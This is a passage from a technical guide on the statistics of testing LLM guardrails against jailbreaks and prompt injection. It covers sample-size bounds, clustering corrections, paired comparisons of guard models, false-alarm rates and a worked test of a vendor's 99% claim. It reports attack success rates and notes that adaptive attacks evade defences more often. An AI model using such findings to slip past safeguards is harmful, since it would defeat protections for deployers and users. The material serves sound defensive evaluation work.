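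But a flawed test can raise ε. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and the tester makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and the reported failure proves almost nothing until someone reads the response. The reader also has to check that the response breaks the vendor's policy; an explanation of website subscriptions, for example, would not. The failure also has to come from the product as sold, or from a configuration that the vendor's claim covers.

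A failure that passes these checks disproves any claim that the product always refuses or blocks such requests. It also gives the vendor something specific to fix. For example, Vidgen and colleagues' results show that Mistral's safety prompt doesn't make the model decline every plainly unsafe request, regardless of how it responded to Mistral's own questions.

The objection doesn't justify percentages or rankings. One confirmed failure is compatible with a rejection rate of 99%, and finding failures in product A but not in product B may only mean that the tester tried harder with A. How strongly B's clean result suggests that it is safe depends on the attack. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A safe system is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to resist that attack. If the attack instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems,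 the ratio would be only 1.5. The second attack would have a high ASR against almost any product, so it would be of little use for choosing between them.

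## How many prompts a claim needs, and a test worked through

A test with no failures proves less than many buyers assume, and how much it proves depends mainly on the number of prompts.

### What a clean result proves

The calculation that turned Cisco's 50 successful jailbreaks into a minimum success rate of 94% also gives a limit for a clean result. If a product gets through n independent prompts without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

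upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, so a product that blocked all of them could still fail on up to about one in 174 similar prompts. With 50 prompts the bound is 5.8%, and with 2,100 it is 0.14%. In all three cases, 3/n is a close enough approximation for mental arithmetic.

The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to test a claim. To support "blocks at least 99%" with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 prompts and no misses. One miss raises the number to 473, and three raise it to 773. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes 2,995 prompts with no misses. Of the datasets in the first section's table, only OR-Bench has that many, and most of its prompts are harmless.

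These bounds treat the test prompts as a random sample from a larger population, an assumption that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes explicit. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of statistical guidance, warns that common analyses of benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. A test of 520 prompts measures a product's failure rate on those prompts but only estimates its rate on all similar prompts, and it is weaker evidence still of the rate on a customer's real traffic. Kaur points out that a product could pass the whole test and still fail constantly in use if it fails on a kind of request that the dataset hardly includes.

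### How far a clean result should change a buyer's mind

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, also calculates how strongly a clean result favours a safer product over a riskier one. If the riskier product fails at rate p and the safer one at half that rate, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer product. With p at 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer product, which is very weak evidence.

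By the same reasoning, a single failure can be evidence that a product is the safer one. If the riskier product fails on 1% of prompts, it should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure is still nearly seven times as likely from the safer product. If the riskier product fails on only 0.1% of prompts, a single failure is about 1.5 times as likely from the riskier product.

Kaur turns these calculations into a table of the number of prompts, all passed without a failure, that each claim requires:

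| Claim | Riskier product fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result is twice as likely from the safer product | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The riskier product has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result is 10 times as likely from the safer product | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A clean result is 100 times as likely from the safer product | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

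The row a buyer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts with even odds, and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last row. Public datasets of a few hundred prompts can support useful claims about failures that happen once in 100 attempts, but not once in 10,000. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't reach the twofold ratio in the first row if the riskier product fails less often than about once in 70,000 attempts.

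The assumption that the safer product fails half as often is somewhat arbitrary. If the less safe product fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts favours a product that fails half as often by about 14 to 1, and one that fails a tenth as often by about 110 to 1. A tester who quotes a likelihood ratio therefore has to state both failure rates.

### Prompts that share a template

All of these numbers assume independent prompts, but many test sets contain large groups of similar ones. Shen and colleagues' 107,250 samples, for example, came from 390 questions and 55 jailbreak wrappers. A guardrail that detects a wrapper will probably block most of the prompts that use it, so the tenth prompt in that wrapper adds little information.

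The usual correction divides the number of prompts by a "design effect":

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference to the result, and 1 if all prompts in a template succeed or fail together.

Suppose a tester puts 25 requests into each of 20 templates, for 500 prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample is about 147. If the product blocks everything, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 2%. If ρ were 1, the effective sample would be only 20 and the bound would be 14%. With ρ at 0.1, spreading the same 500 prompts over 250 templates would raise the effective sample to about 455.

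When a test finds no failures, the tester can't estimate ρ from it, because there are no failures to form clusters. The tester must take a value from a similar test or assume a cautious one. Kaur also treats the formula as an approximation and recommends reporting a bound from a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of failure varies from template to template.

The correction can be very large. Waibl and colleagues measured a design effect of about 53 in a collection of attacks with more than 800 variations on each of ten harmful requests, so its roughly 8,000 prompts were about as informative as 155 independent ones. With groups that large, a correlation of only about 0.06 is enough to produce that design effect. In the jailbreak dataset they built themselves, with up to nine versions of each of 620 harmful requests, the median design effect was 1.8.

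Testers often omit this correction. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering made the true standard error three times the naive one.

Repeating the same prompts can't replace adding new ones, because repeats reduce only the uncertainty from random variation in a model's replies. In Miller's example, two replies to each question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies could cut it by more than two-thirds.

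### Comparing two products

Showing that one product is better than another usually takes more prompts than putting a bound on one product's failure rate. If the two products fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and each gets its own sample, the number of prompts per product is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z_α is set by how often the tester is willing to report a difference that doesn't exist, and z_β by how often the test should detect one that does. Kaur applies this to a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs about 3,679 prompts per product, or 4,670 if the test has to allow for a change in either direction. AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the fall, and HarmBench's 400 text requests have a 19% chance. Larger gaps are much easier to detect. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, in either direction,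 takes about 430 prompts per product.

Running both products on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the safer product fails only on prompts where the other also fails, and about 1,300 prompts would be enough to detect the drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse such paired results. It ignores the prompts on which the products agree. Let b be the number that product A catches and product B misses, and c the reverse. If the products were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The version that Waibl and colleagues used for larger samples is

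χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B classified the same 1,100 harmful requests. Qwen3Guard caught 29 that Granite Guardian missed, and Granite Guardian caught nine that Qwen3Guard missed. This gives χ² = 19²/38 = 9.5. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about two of every 1,000 such tests. A tester who compared only the detection rates, 94.9% and 93.1%, as if they came from separate samples would get a probability of about 7% and probably call the difference inconclusive.

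When two products with the same score are each compared with a third, the evidence of a difference can also be stronger for one than for the other. PolyGuard and a small Mistral model each caught 92.9% of the requests. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gave different results on 46 requests, of which Qwen3Guard caught 34 and PolyGuard caught 12. The Mistral model and Qwen3Guard gave different results on 71, of which Qwen3Guard caught 46 and the Mistral model caught 25. The second split is weaker evidence of a real difference, even though the gap in scores is about the same.

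When there are very few disagreements, the tester can calculate the probability directly by treating each one as a coin toss. By chance, five disagreements would all favour the same product 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. So a vendor that beats a rival on four or five prompts and gets the same result on the rest hasn't shown that its product is better.

The more pairs of models a tester compares, the more likely one pair is to appear different by luck. Young's ten guard models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would appear to differ even if all ten models were identical. Waibl and colleagues divided the threshold by ten, the number of pairs they tested, and found Qwen3Guard's lead over Granite Guardian significant. It would not have been significant if they had tested all 276 possible pairs. In their jailbreak tests, two of ten differences that had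 seemed significant were no longer significant after they allowed for clustering.

A tester also has to run the same comparison on harmless prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does the paired and clustered calculations.

### When attacks are rare

As the figures for NVIDIA's jailbreak detector showed, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

Suppose a bank's assistant gets 50,000 messages a day, one in every 1,000 of which is an attack. The guardrail catches 98% of attacks and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%. It will catch 49 of the 50 attacks and also block 999 of the 49,950 harmless messages, so about 95% of its alarms are false. In general, if a share π of messages are attacks,

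share of alarms that are real = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since the guardrail would catch one more attack and still block 999 customers. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show a rate that low, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, so XSTest's 250 safe questions are far too few.

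*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for real detectors. One had a respectable AUC of 0.879 but raised about 12 false alarms for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks. At 0.1%, only one alarm in 250 would be real. The detector also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of deliberately difficult ones, so an FPR is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the tester used.

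### Running a NeMo Guardrails configuration on public datasets

Testing a guardrail on labelled prompts now takes little programming. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (September 2026), Red Hat demonstrates EvalHub, an open-source platform that can run NeMo Guardrails configurations on public datasets. It has two ready-made benchmarks for this, one for jailbreaks and prompt injections and the other for toxicity and profanity.

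A short settings file for each dataset lists the dataset's name on Hugging Face, the prompt and label columns, and which labels the guardrail should block or allow. The tester then runs one command that names the benchmark and the folder with the guardrail's configuration. EvalHub sends the prompts through the guardrail and compares each decision with the prompt's label.

Red Hat tried two configurations on the jailbreak benchmark. The first uses regular expressions to search for suspicious text patterns. The second uses a classifier based on DeBERTa, the small language model that did well in Zizzo and colleagues' tests. The last row is calculated from the mix of prompts that Red Hat's figures imply.

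| Configuration | Correct overall | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 51.1% | 16.5% | 96.7% | 14 ms |
| DeBERTa classifier | 88.9% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 45 ms |
| Program that blocks everything | about 57% | 100% | 0% | |

Red Hat describes the pattern-matching guardrail as slightly better than a coin toss, but a program that blocked everything would have scored higher.

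In this test, 97.9% of the prompts that the DeBERTa configuration blocked were attacks. If only one message in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would lower that share to about 3.5%. Red Hat's results also omit the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate intervals for them.

A tester should also check the labels before relying on them. Red Hat gives an example of a prompt that one dataset labels a jailbreak, though it only asks the model to end its answer with Shakespeare's name. A guardrail that allowed this prompt would be marked wrong for what looks like the right decision.

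### A full test of "blocks 99% of jailbreaks"

Suppose a vendor advertises a guardrail that "blocks 99% of jailbreaks", and a bank wants to check the claim before buying the guardrail. The test results below are invented.

The tester first writes down what the claim means. The claim is about the guardrail, so the model's own refusals don't count. The attacker in this threat model sends a single message in English that puts a forbidden request inside a jailbreak, and gets one attempt. The tester also decides how to read the result: the test contradicts the claim if the whole 95% interval is below 99%, supports it if all of the interval is above 99%, and is otherwise inconclusive. Kaur recommends registering such criteria in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results.

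Refuting this claim takes far fewer prompts than confirming it. If the guardrail actually blocks 95% of jailbreaks, about 100 independent prompts will usually show that it falls short of 99%. Showing that it does better than 99% takes about 2,500 prompts if its true rate is 99.5%. The bank settles for a smaller test, which can find a serious shortfall but will confirm the claim only if the guardrail blocks almost every prompt.

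AdvBench and the HarmBench behaviour list don't fit the claim because they contain plain requests. The tester takes 60 wrappers from Shen and colleagues' collection and the 300 StrongREJECT questions that remain after dropping 13 that the vendor's policy doesn't clearly forbid. The tester puts ten questions in each wrapper and uses each question in two wrappers, which gives 600 attack prompts.

The vendor may have trained on these prompts, so people who have never used the guardrail write another 200 jailbreaks, each with its own wrapper. For harmless prompts, the tester uses XSTest's 250 safe questions and 3,000 past customer messages that bank staff have checked. EvalHub can run the unpublished prompts too if the tester adds them as a labelled dataset.

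The tester sends every prompt to the model both with and without the guardrail, using the settings the bank would use in practice. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce random variation, because that changes the behaviour under test. The tester does both runs in the same week, since online products can change without notice. Over about six months, Waibl and colleagues saw Lakera Guard's FPR on plain requests rise from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because of an update. The tester also needs a rule for missing verdicts, since one OpenAI model that Waibl and colleagues tested as a guard gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the prompts. In this test, a prompt without a verdict counts as blocked only if the bank's software would block it.

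The guardrail's results are as follows:

| Prompts | Sent | Blocked | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | 600 | 588 | 98.0% | 95.8% to 99.1% |
| New jailbreaks | 200 | 174 | 87.0% | 81.6% to 91.0% |
| XSTest safe questions | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 5.2% to 12.0% |
| Customer messages | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.09% to 0.44% |

The first interval allows for the shared wrappers. With ten prompts per wrapper and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 600 prompts are about as informative as 316 independent ones. After this correction, the results on the published jailbreaks are inconclusive. The uncorrected interval would be 96.5% to 98.9%, and the tester would have wrongly concluded that the results contradicted the claim.

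The results on the new jailbreaks do contradict the claim, because even the top of the interval for them is well below 99%. The test can't show whether the guardrail did worse on these jailbreaks because they were unfamiliar or because they were harder, but the vendor's claim covers both kinds. The vendor could reasonably object if some of the new prompts asked for things its policy allows, so the tester has people check the 26 misses against the policy.

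To find out how much the guardrail helps, the tester needs to know which of the model's answers were harmful. A language model judges the 600 replies that the model gave to the published jailbreaks without the guardrail, and flags 104. Two people read all 104 and confirm 81. They also read a random 100 of the 496 unflagged replies and find two harmful ones:

estimated harmful replies = 81 + 496 × 2/100 ≈ 91

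Two in 100 is a rough estimate, so the true total could be from about 84 to 116. Reading more of the unflagged replies would narrow that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for a judge's errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

With the guardrail on, only 12 prompts reached the model, so the two people read all 12 replies and found five harmful. The guardrail stopped about 95% of the published jailbreaks that would have worked (1 − 5/91). That figure changes by only about a point across the range of estimates. For the new jailbreaks, they read every reply and found 40 harmful without the guardrail and 12 with it, a 70% reduction.

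The customer messages give the most useful false positive rate, since XSTest is difficult by design. If one message in 1,000 were an attack as hard to catch as the new jailbreaks, the guardrail would raise about 2.3 false alarms for every attack it caught. The bank might well accept that, because the guardrail would wrongly block only one customer message in 500.

The bank can report the result like this: "In one week of October 2026, at the settings we plan to use, the guardrail blocked 98.0% of 600 published English jailbreaks (95% interval 95.8% to 99.1%) and 87.0% of 200 new ones (81.6% to 91.0%), and wrongly blocked 0.2% of 3,000 customer messages." It can add that the claim of 99% didn't hold for the new jailbreaks.

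Neither percentage shows what share of determined attackers the guardrail would stop, because attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed datasets suggest. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences tested on one model, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.
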